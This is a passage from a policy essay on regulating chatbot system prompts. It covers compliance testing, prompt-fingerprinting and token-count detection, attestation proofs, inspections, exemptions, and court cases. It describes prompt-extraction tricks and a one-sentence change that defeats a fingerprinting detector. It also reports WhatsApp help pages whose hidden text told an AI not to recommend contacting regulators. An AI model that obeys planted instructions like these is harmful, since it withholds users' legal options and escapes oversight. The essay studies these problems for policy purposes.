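| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
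| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service with a million conversations a day would break a ban on claiming to be human in 1,000 of them. If only 2,000 of the million conversations triggered the self-harm rule, it would miss about two students a day at the same rate, or 730 a year.

A test that allows no failures can reject good products. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would fail at least one of 299 tests about 26% of the time. The regulator could instead run 473 tests and allow one failure. This gives the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but the good chatbot passes about 92% of the time, so a small company has reason to prefer the longer test.

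These figures apply only to the version of the chatbot that the tester reached. The tester should use ordinary accounts, spread over several days and regions, because a company that recognizes the regulator's account can give it a special prompt. Periodic testing could also miss bad instructions that run only briefly, like those that ran for sixteen hours in July 2025.

A perfect score also doesn't show why the chatbot passed. It may have given the crisis number because of the required sentence, the developer's training or a filter. The cause doesn't matter under a behavior mandate, but under an instruction mandate the official still doesn't know whether the company has complied.

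### Detecting a prompt from outside

An official could ask the chatbot for its instructions, or trick it into repeating them. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier research such tricks recovered the prompts of commercial systems more than 80% of the time. But a chatbot's description of its own prompt is weak evidence. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, to show its prompt, it said it could not and agreed that its instructions forbade this. Willison first reported this as a deliberate restriction. He later added that the refusal might be a display fault, and that a prompt another user had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

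A less direct way for a regulator to check whether a company is running a disclosed prompt is a statistical test, which requires access to the same model. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) proposes collecting many answers from the model with the known prompt, collecting answers to the same questions from the company's service, and checking whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. The study found that even small changes to a prompt could shift the answers enough to detect.

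Chen and colleagues tested a related method on a larger scale, to help companies find out whether a competitor has stolen their prompt. They collected 288,000 answers from four models across eight kinds of task. Their software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures whether the competitor's answers are closer to those produced by the original prompt or by an unrelated one. Twenty-five questions, each asked three times, were usually enough to tell.

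On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the answers. The share was 42.9% for grade-school math problems, where prompts affect how a model sets out its working, but only 1.7% for multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and averaged 0.725 when they ran on different models.

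This is impressive for a method that needs no cooperation from the company, but Chen and colleagues compared prompts for different tasks. A regulator would need to distinguish a tutor's prompt that contains the self-harm sentence from an otherwise identical prompt that doesn't. The two prompts would probably produce the same algebra lessons, and their outputs would differ mainly when a student mentioned self-harm. To tell them apart, an official would probably have to send such a message, and it would then be simpler to check whether the reply includes the crisis number.

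The method also recognized copies after another AI model had completely rewritten the prompt, scoring at least 0.889. This helps detect stolen prompts, but it is much less useful to a regulator who has mandated exact words, because a paraphrase would look like the original.

Evasion is easy in some cases. Chen and colleagues added one sentence asking for a formal academic tone, and the method's score on a task with short, structured answers fell from 0.978 to 0.547, which is close to guessing. The same sentence made almost no difference on the multiple-choice questions. They tried only a few such tricks on two tasks, and they advise against using the method on anyone who may know about it, which would include a company subject to a published inspection procedure.

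Token counts can reveal hidden text more directly. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token and report how many tokens each request contained. If a tester sends a message that should be 12 tokens long but is billed for 37, the service has probably added 25 tokens of its own.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 75 services offered through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Token counts for 44% of the services didn't match the model's official chat template. That figure overstates how common hidden text is, because some services used fewer tokens than expected or gave inconsistent counts. Nine services consistently added tokens. Five of them added only one, and the largest addition was 25, enough for a sentence or two.

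The official could check the homework company's prompt in a similar way, using the token count on its bills from the developer. If the company disclosed a 400-token prompt and every request contained 460 tokens more than the student's message and the normal formatting, the official could ask about the other 60. But the count comes from the service under investigation, and it shows only the length of the addition, so a company could replace the self-harm sentence with another of the same length without changing the count. The method also requires public details of how the model divides text into tokens. Wang and colleagues could calculate the expected count for only 84 of the 358 services listed on OpenRouter.

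Their main test addresses a related problem, whether a service has secretly replaced its model. A replacement matters because a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. The tester offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which it picks. Models have stable preferences, and the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts without changing the model, the test wrongly reported a replacement in 7% of cases, compared with 53% and 67% for two methods based on the wording of answers.

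The test needs 1,000 queries and costs less than a dollar. But in one experiment, a service escaped detection while sending 60% of requests to a cheaper model. So a regulator could use the test to notice that the homework company's supplier had switched models completely, but not to certify which model handled each conversation.

### Evidence from the server

Attestation is meant to replace these inferences with evidence that a particular conversation used particular software or text. The simplest version is a signed record. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes one that existing AI services could attach to their answers.

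The software calculates a hash of the request and a hash of the reply, and the company signs the pair with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nobody has altered either text. If the homework company adds its system prompt to the student's message before passing it on, it can sign a receipt that links the hash of the student's message to the hash of the expanded request. An inspector could later ask for the expanded request and check that its hash matches the one in the receipt.

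Checking a signed record took only about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in Guan's prototype, which ran on a single computer with a simulated model. Signed records would be valuable in a lawsuit because the company couldn't rewrite a transcript after an injury without detection. But a company that lies about the prompt when it creates the record will still produce a valid signature on a false statement, and Guan states that the system doesn't prove the absence of hidden prompts.

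Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the company. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the server's owner can't read or change. When the program loads, the processor calculates a hash of it and signs that hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. A regulator can compare this hash with the hash of a version it has already inspected. The user's device can then encrypt messages so that only that program can open them.

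This works as a check on prompts only if the hash covers the prompt. If the approved program reads its prompt from an ordinary file, the company can change the file without changing the program's hash. The program would have to include the prompt, or record a new hash every time it loaded a prompt.

The regulator still has to trust the chipmaker. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the method depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. The method also ties the service to certain processors and doesn't cover the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

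Song's own system relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It produces a proof that a reply came from a specific model and a specific hidden prompt, without revealing either:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a code similar to a hash, that fixes the model, its settings and its hidden prompts. A setup proof shows that the commitment is well formed.
2. The model answers the user normally while other software records its calculations.
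3. Afterwards the company commits to that record. A formula based on the commitment then selects random parts of the calculation to check, so the company can't choose the parts it got right.
4. The company publishes a proof that those parts are correct and that the hidden prompt matches the original commitment. Anyone can check it on an ordinary computer.

A regulator would still need the company to reveal the text behind the commitment to learn what the prompt contains. The regulator could then confirm that the same text was used for any reply that came with a valid proof. This comes closest to showing which instructions were running.

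Proving a reply still takes a lot of computing time. One proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and leading chatbots are hundreds of times larger. At that speed, proving one reply in each of a million daily conversations would take about 5,200 processors running all day. A regulator could instead pick 299 replies at random and demand proofs of those, which would take about 37 processor-hours. The company would have to store the records of all its calculations until it knew which replies the regulator had chosen.

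The default settings also let a company skip or alter just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the words in a reply, and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch large-scale cheating, such as using a cheaper model, rather than small edits. Reducing the limit to 10% would multiply the cost of each proof by about 6.6. The hidden prompt is fully checked at any limit, but a company could still remove the crisis number from a reply and pass.

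In the current version, each prompt change also requires a new setup proof, which took about an hour for the same small model, whereas the homework company can now edit its prompt in a minute. The developer also sees this prompt, because it arrives as part of the request, so a regulator checking the developer's proof would need the complete request from the homework company.

All three methods concern what went into the model and what came out. A proof that the self-harm sentence was present doesn't show that the model obeyed it, so the regulator would still have to read the reply.

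### Conversations the company can't read

Much of the evidence about chatbots comes from stored conversations. For example, the Raine family's claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages depends on OpenAI having kept some record of them. Some services are now designed not to keep such records.

In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute for AI features too demanding for a phone. It processes requests on secure servers and deletes the data after answering. Apple designed it so that even its own staff can't read a request. In 2025, Meta announced a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. These systems are good for privacy, and a teenager may be more willing to ask for help in a chat that nobody else can see.

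But if the homework company offered such a mode, it couldn't look through old conversations for missed crises or give an auditor a sample of them. After an injury, the only transcript might be on the student's phone, if the student hadn't deleted it. A screenshot is easy to fake, so the company could dispute it. A signed record stored on the phone would let the family show that the company's server had produced those words.

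Private modes don't affect black-box tests, in which the tester already has both sides of the conversation. The company could also keep some statistics without storing any messages. The program on the secure server could add one to a counter whenever it gave out the crisis number, which would be enough for the annual count California requires. But without the messages, nobody could later check whether the count was right or find the students the program had missed.

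Hardware that keeps conversations private can also provide evidence about the model's instructions. An iPhone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute only if the server can show that it is running software from a public list. A chatbot provider could put the hash of its system prompt on such a list. Regulators would then know more about what the model was told to do, but less about what users said. That might be a good trade for an instruction mandate, but a regulator enforcing a behavior mandate would lose its best source of information about real failures.

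### Inspectors, version histories and insiders

Legal powers can fill some of the gaps technical methods leave. An inspector with access to the homework company's server could send a test message and read the full text the software passes to the model. This would reveal instructions from every part of the company's code, including any the official prompt file omits. The developer adds its own message on its own servers, so somebody would have to inspect those too. The EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

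An inspection shows only which instructions are running at the time. An inspector who checked Grok's server at one random moment in July 2025 would have had about a 2% chance of catching instructions that ran for 16 hours. Surprise visits discourage a company from running a bad prompt for months, but they rarely catch a brief mistake.

A complete version history deals with brief mistakes much better. The law could require a company to keep every prompt it has used, with the times it was live, the users who received it and the person who approved it. A thousand versions of a 3,000-word prompt take up only about 20 megabytes, so storage is not an obstacle. The company could label each conversation with its prompt version number, even in a private mode. The student's family could then find out which instructions applied on a particular evening, rather than those in use when the lawsuit began.

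If employees filled in this record when they approved a change, it would probably have missed both Grok incidents. In May someone got around the approval process, and in July the harmful text came from code that the published history didn't cover. The company's software should therefore make the entry when it sends the assembled text to the model, and immediately send a hash to someone outside the company. The homework company could do this with a few lines of code, and it would cost far less than a proof of inference. A company that deliberately sent the model one text and logged another would still get away with it, unless an inspector or an employee noticed.

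Employees are often the only people who know that a company keeps a second prompt or treats test accounts differently. Meta's chatbot rules became public through a leak rather than a test or an audit. The hashes would make such leaks more useful. If an employee of the homework company gave the regulator a prompt telling the tutor not to mention crisis lines, the regulator could check the prompt's hash against those the company had filed. A match would prove that the document was genuine. Without a match, the document might be a forgery or an unused draft, but it might also be a prompt that the company had kept out of its log, and an inspector would know what to look for.

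Legal protection for these employees is uneven. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced models, but it focuses on catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover someone at the homework company who reported a missing sentence about self-harm. Managers at a company with a dozen employees could also guess who made the report.

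## How companies avoid or dilute such rules, and what enforcement has achieved

A company can legally avoid a rule about instructions, which is usually cheaper than forging a log or running a secret prompt. It can lobby for a definition that leaves out its product, or decide for itself that the rule doesn't apply. It can comply with the text in a way that changes very little, or put a contrary instruction somewhere the rule doesn't reach. It can also run its product on a downloaded model or from another country. Chatbot laws are still new, so the best measurements come from rules on hiring software and website cookies.

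### Falling outside the definition

Many exemptions are sensible, since a bot that tracks parcels has little need for a suicide protocol. The law firm Kelley Drye's guide *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* explains that California's SB 243 leaves out customer service bots, video game features and voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Colorado's HB26-1263 had a longer list of exemptions. One version from the Colorado General Assembly exempted bots that a business uses only internally and theme park bots that talk only about the park.

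Another exemption could exclude much larger products from the law. The bill originally left out any chatbot that was "a feature within another software application", provided that the application wasn't itself a conversational AI service (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The law could then protect a teenager using a standalone chatbot app but not one using much the same chatbot inside another app.

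Transformer's March 2026 article *Six states, one playbook* found this exemption in five of six similar state bills and noted that it could spare Meta and Google. The bills also limited lawsuits by users, and some applied the rules for children only in narrow circumstances. Arizona's applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a child who used a chatbot without an account would get none of the extra protection. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected that the age provisions in Hawaii's version could push companies into checking everyone's age.

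Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who wrote the exemptions. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the technology industry had heavy input into many state bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Google's lobbying for these bills is documented, but similar wording in six states is only circumstantial evidence of a common author.

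Legislators can narrow an exemption without abolishing it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) proposed exempting an embedded chatbot only if it wasn't part of a social media platform and wasn't designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. That would bring Instagram's chatbots back under the law but probably still exempt a writing assistant in a word processor. It would also make the system prompt useful evidence, because an instruction to act like a devoted friend would show what the company designed the chatbot to do.

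Small changes of wording can matter just as much. *House Floor Amendment* (Camacho, 2026) proposed exempting chatbots confined to a narrow topic only if they couldn't "maintain dialogue" about suicide or self-harm. The Senate amendment apparently replaced "maintain" with "encourage". The new rule may be better, though it looks weaker. Under the House wording, a homework tutor that responded kindly to a suicidal student might lose its exemption, which would give the company a reason to make the tutor change the subject.

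Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act on May 29, 2026. Within a month, Fox and Shah (2026) had published *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*.

Companies fairly argue that broad definitions catch harmless products. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California’s AI Companion Bills* quotes Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, on AB 1064, the 2025 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed: "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition." Kovacevich's group takes money from companies the bill would have regulated, but New York's new law shows that the problem is real, since its definition seems to cover a homework tutor with no companion features.

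Lobbying also fails sometimes. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak with the governor shortly before the legislature passed SB 1119. Newsom signed it anyway. However, SB 1119 requires an independent audit only every two years and gives smaller companies until 2032, whereas the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) described its companion bill, AB 2023, as requiring one every year.

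### Deciding that the rule does not apply

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves each company to judge whether the law covers it. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must get an independent audit of the software for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and put a notice in the job listing. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The law applies only if the software plays a predominant role in the decision. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, points out that employers can therefore legitimately say they aren't covered if they make sure human managers play that role. An outsider can't easily tell whether a manager weighs the software's score carefully or approves whatever it recommends.

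For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices (3.3%). Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same project, gives figures for the 267 employers with job openings in the city. Even among these, only 14 (about 5%) had posted audits and 12 (about 4%) had posted notices.

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the numbers can't establish that. Let $s$ be the share of employers that the law covers and $c$ the share of those that comply. The investigators could observe only the product:

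$$s \times c = 0.046$$

When an employer posts nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it. The estimated compliance rate therefore depends on how many of these employers the law covered: 92% if it covered 5% of them, but only about 9% if it covered half.

Companies published more audit results over time, but slowly. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find results from only five companies. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, all the public ones they knew of.

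The city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, did little to find out who was exempt. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the verdict that enforcement was "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, gives the numbers:

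- The agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.
- The agency received two complaints in two years.
- The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline 12 times about the law, and operators routed only three of the calls correctly.

The low number of complaints is unsurprising because applicants can't complain about software they weren't told about. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. So employers that ignored the law completely were harder to catch than those that published something inspectors could criticize.

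Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. This helped applicants only if the managers who replaced the tools were less biased.

Enforcement may also improve. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), says that Commissioner Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has more staff and money and has made the agency more aggressive.

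Several chatbot rules also let companies decide whether a requirement applies to them. A California operator decides whether a reasonable person would mistake its chatbot for a human, and a New York tutoring company may decide that its product provides only "research or technical assistance". A legislature could require any company that relies on such an exemption to file a short explanation. Regulators could then check the explanation, and a false one would itself be a violation.

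### Complying in form

A company can display what the law requires while defeating its purpose, as cookie banners on European websites show. EU law requires a site to get consent before it stores cookies that it doesn't strictly need, such as those that track people for advertising, so most visitors see a banner asking for consent. But the company that runs the site designs the banner, and it earns more when visitors agree.

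In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular UK websites that used common consent software. Only 11.8% met minimum legal conditions, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. They also tested banners on 40 people and found that removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Both versions would have complied with a law that required only a banner and a choice.

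A site that lets visitors refuse cookies may still ignore the refusal. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula and colleagues built software that clicked through the banners on 97,000 websites popular in the EU and compared each choice with the cookies the site then set. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected data after a refusal. The exact figure is uncertain because the software could only estimate each cookie's purpose, but even a large error would leave many sites ignoring refusals.

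Regulators have had more success when they tested sites themselves. In January 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said it had checked the country's 200 most popular websites and raised concerns with 134 of them. It extended the checks to the top 1,000, and in December it reported that more than 95% met its basic requirements. Those requirements are simpler than what Bouhoula's team measured, and the sites are among the most visible in the country, so the two results don't conflict. The UK result suggests that companies will fix an obvious fault once a regulator has looked at their site and written to them about it.

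Large fines have worked too. In January 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Google added a "reject all" button in Europe within months. In September 2025 CNIL fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly because its site placed cookies even after visitors had refused them. CNIL objected to how the cookie banners worked, and polite wording did not excuse them.

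A legislature can also take the design of a privacy choice away from the company. California's AB 566 requires web browsers to offer a setting that automatically tells every site not to sell or share the user's data, so sites don't design their own banners for that choice. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reports that Google organized opposition behind the scenes. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill openly, calling it unclear and hard to implement. Governor Newsom signed the bill in October 2025.

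A required sentence in a system prompt is more like the banner than the browser setting, because the company controls the text around it. The homework company could include the self-harm sentence word for word, then surround it with twenty paragraphs about keeping students cheerful and on task. Those paragraphs could weaken the sentence's effect even if the company meant no harm, and an inspector would still find the sentence in the prompt.

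### A contrary instruction in another layer

In October 2026 Dan Saltman of Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found instructions to an AI in WhatsApp's help pages. Visitors couldn't see them, but the site sent them to every browser in the pages' code. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that he and his colleagues read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help center and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

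One block covered people who wanted to delete their account but had lost their phone or number. The AI had to explain that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts automatically after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The block also included the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another block applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. The AI then had to avoid citing privacy laws, even if the user raised them first, and suggest consulting a legal professional.

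WhatsApp's published privacy policy for Europe tells users the opposite. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) quotes the policy as saying that users have the right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another competent authority, so a regulator who read only the policy would have found nothing wrong.

Meta's WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the text was meant for its own support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug. A spokesperson said the company wanted its support bots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, reports that WIRED's journalists confirmed the hidden text in archived copies of the pages. WhatsApp had removed all 102 blocks by October 18.

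The explanation is plausible for the block about lawsuits, because a support bot could easily misinterpret the EU's privacy law and sending the user to a lawyer is reasonable. It is less plausible for the block about deletion, because telling a locked-out user that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp already tells users this in its own policy.

Most of the blocks were harmless. They clarified confusing terms or described paid plans, and one was an instruction never to suggest entering a false age. Saltman read the instructions but didn't test the bot's answers, so nobody has established whether it followed the two troubling blocks. There is also no evidence that WhatsApp chose the help pages to hide anything from regulators. An employee who maintains an article about deleting accounts might naturally put notes for the bot in the same file.

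The case still poses a problem for a prompt disclosure rule. The instructions were attached to help articles, which a support bot would normally look up as needed, so they were probably in the retrieved text rather than the system prompt. If a law had required WhatsApp to disclose the bot's system prompt, the company might have handed over a complete and accurate document that didn't mention regulators. An instruction mandate would have the same gap. A system prompt could include "Tell users about their legal rights" while a help article contained an instruction to leave one out, and the bot might well follow the more specific instruction.

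If a law defined the prompt as everything that reaches the model, including retrieved text, the disclosure would have to cover 545 help pages that change constantly, and officials would have to find two bad blocks among a hundred ordinary ones. Testing the bot would be simpler. An official could write, "I've lost my phone and you won't delete my account. Who can I complain to?" and read the answer.

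### Downloaded models and foreign operators

Most US chatbot laws apply to whoever offers the chatbot to the public. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that this operator is responsible whichever model it uses. The homework company therefore couldn't escape a duty by switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

But it would lose a layer of private enforcement. Anthropic can audit a customer that serves children and close its account. After someone downloads a model, its developer has no account to close and usually can't see the conversations. The new operator can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the AI company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about Tiananmen Square. Many people would consider that an improvement, but it shows how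 a company in one country can train out behavior that another country's government wants. A less scrupulous operator could similarly train a model to stop offering crisis numbers.

Some users have no operator to regulate. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) covers those who make a conversational service publicly available or offer one to consumers. A teenager who runs a downloaded AI companion on a home computer probably isn't using anyone's service, so the act probably wouldn't apply.

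Foreign companies may deny that a law applies to them. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind the chatbot replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't cover them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still download the model itself.

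The same authority fined Luka, the San Francisco company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data and no effective way to keep children out. Regulators can therefore act against a company abroad, especially one that wants to keep its customers or its place in an app store. They have much less influence over an anonymous website that would reopen under another name.

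### What enforcers have penalized

California's first bot law took effect in July 2019 and has produced no well-known penalty, probably partly because of its wording. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law forbids using a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, for the purpose of knowingly deceiving them about the content, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A prosecutor has to prove all of this, so the law wouldn't cover a companion bot that let a lonely user believe it was human without selling anything.

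SB 243 avoids most of these difficulties because its test is whether a reasonable person would be misled, which a court can judge from the product. But neither SB 243 nor New York's 2025 law on AI companions has yet led to a widely reported penalty. Both laws are about a year old, and a company can meet their clearest requirement with a banner and a timer, so there may be few simple violations to find.

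Enforcers and private plaintiffs have instead relied mostly on older laws about deception, negligence, unsafe products and personal data.

| Who acted | Against whom | What they objected to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian airline passenger | Air Canada | Its chatbot gave wrong advice about a refund | About C$812 in 2024 |
| FTC | DoNotPay | It advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers | $193,000 and limits on its claims in 2025 |
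| Italy's data protection authority | Luka | Unlawful use of data and no effective age checks | €5 million fine in 2025 |
| Several families | Character.AI and Google | Chatbots harmed their children | Settlements in January 2026 |
| Kentucky's attorney general | Character.AI | The app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse | First lawsuit by a state, filed in January 2026 |

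None of these cases depended on the wording of a system prompt. The Air Canada case was small, but it suggests that accurate text in one place may not excuse a misleading answer in another. The airline's website had a page with the correct refund policy, and Air Canada argued that the passenger could have read it. The tribunal still held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer.

Lawsuits involving teenagers have had the largest visible effects. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits in federal and state courts over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Cynthia Montoya of Colorado was one of the parents who settled with Character.AI. Her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide in November 2023. Juliana's phone contained conversations in which the company's bots introduced sexual content she hadn't asked for. She at first replied with messages such as "I'd like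 it if you stopped".

By early 2026 both Meta and Character.AI had barred minors from their chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Character.AI announced its ban while families were suing it and more than two months before SB 243 took effect. Bad publicity and the prospect of new laws probably contributed to the decision, along with the lawsuits. Withdrawing the product from teenagers was a much bigger change than adding a notice would have been.

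However, private lawsuits are a poor way to set standards. They usually begin after someone has been badly hurt, and a settlement leaves other companies without a ruling on what the defendant should have done. Lawsuits also work best against rich defendants. A company with a dozen employees might go bankrupt before paying a large judgment, and its product could have harmed many students by then.

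Another lawsuit shows why giving out a crisis number may not satisfy a court. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in October 2025, alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged him to commit acts of mass violence. Google replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Both statements could be true, in which case a required sentence about self-harm would have worked as intended, and the dispute would be about everything else the chatbot wrote.

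Government enforcers have mainly gathered information and issued warnings. In 2025 the FTC ordered Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snap and OpenAI to explain how they develop companion chatbots, make money from engagement and test for harm to children. These orders were part of a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. In a letter described by Kelley Drye, 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" answers may violate existing consumer protection and children's privacy laws. If they are right, states can act against a flattering chatbot without proving that anything was missing from its prompt. Kentucky went to court although it was not among the 12 states that had passed a companion chatbot law by September 2026.

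### Which designs have produced results

Enforcement achieved more when someone outside the company examined what the product did and could make bad results expensive for the company. CNIL counted clicks, the UK regulator tested websites, and the families had transcripts. Local Law 144 required publication and carried modest fines, but it let employers decide whether it covered them and relied on complaints from people who often didn't know that employers had used software to assess them.

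This comparison is imperfect. Cookie banners are public, so a regulator can test thousands of them without anyone's help, whereas a chatbot may behave badly only after weeks of conversation. Lawsuits over children's deaths also attract attention that a missing job notice would not. A rule about prompts, backed by frequent inspections and heavy fines, might work better than Local Law 144 did, but no government has tried one.

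Several of the bills that Transformer examined would let only the attorney general enforce them. Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, warned that many attorneys general lack the staff and often have to ask for money. Companies object that letting individuals sue encourages frivolous claims, and a law that paid $1,000 for every missed reminder could attract some. A legislature could reduce that risk by letting people sue only if they were harmed, as SB 1119 does.

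New York is adding staff before its stricter law takes effect in January 2027. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reports that the state attorney general has created a unit to protect residents' safety and privacy from AI harms. The unit can receive reports through the website that the new law requires, but its investigators will also have to use some of the chatbots themselves, because a 14-year-old who is attached to a chatbot may be no more likely to complain than a job applicant who never heard about the software.

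## How far governments may dictate instructions

If New York's new unit sues a company, the company may argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which limits the power of US governments to restrict or compel speech, including speech by businesses. But courts are much more lenient when a law requires a company to state facts about a product than when it requires the company to express an opinion.

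### When a state can make a company speak

A state that compels speech must normally pass strict scrutiny. It has to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and burdens no more speech than necessary, and most rules fail. The main exception for businesses comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under this exception, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a company's own service if the requirement reasonably relates to a purpose such as preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

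*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) set limits on this exception. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice concerned somebody else's services and abortion is controversial. California had also required unlicensed centers to state that they were unlicensed. That was a plain fact about the center itself, but the Court found that the state hadn't shown a real problem and that the requirement was unduly burdensome, since an advertisement might have had to carry a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

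Lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly the exception applies. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the Food and Drug Administration's first graphic cigarette warnings. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, accepted a later set, reasoning that a picture can be factual even if it upsets people. A Texas judge then put those warnings on hold for a reason unrelated to free speech.

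*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more relevant to system prompts. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. In a settlement, California gave up that requirement but kept the duty to publish terms of service. Requiring the homework company to hand over its existing prompt resembles the duty to publish terms of service, while requiring it to explain what "bias" means in its prompt is closer to the reporting requirement that California gave up.

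### Is a chatbot's output speech?

These tests protect speech, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies qualify. The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her son's death. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

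The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output like any other expression. It compares the reminders and crisis referrals that New York requires to requirements that several states have tried to impose on social media.

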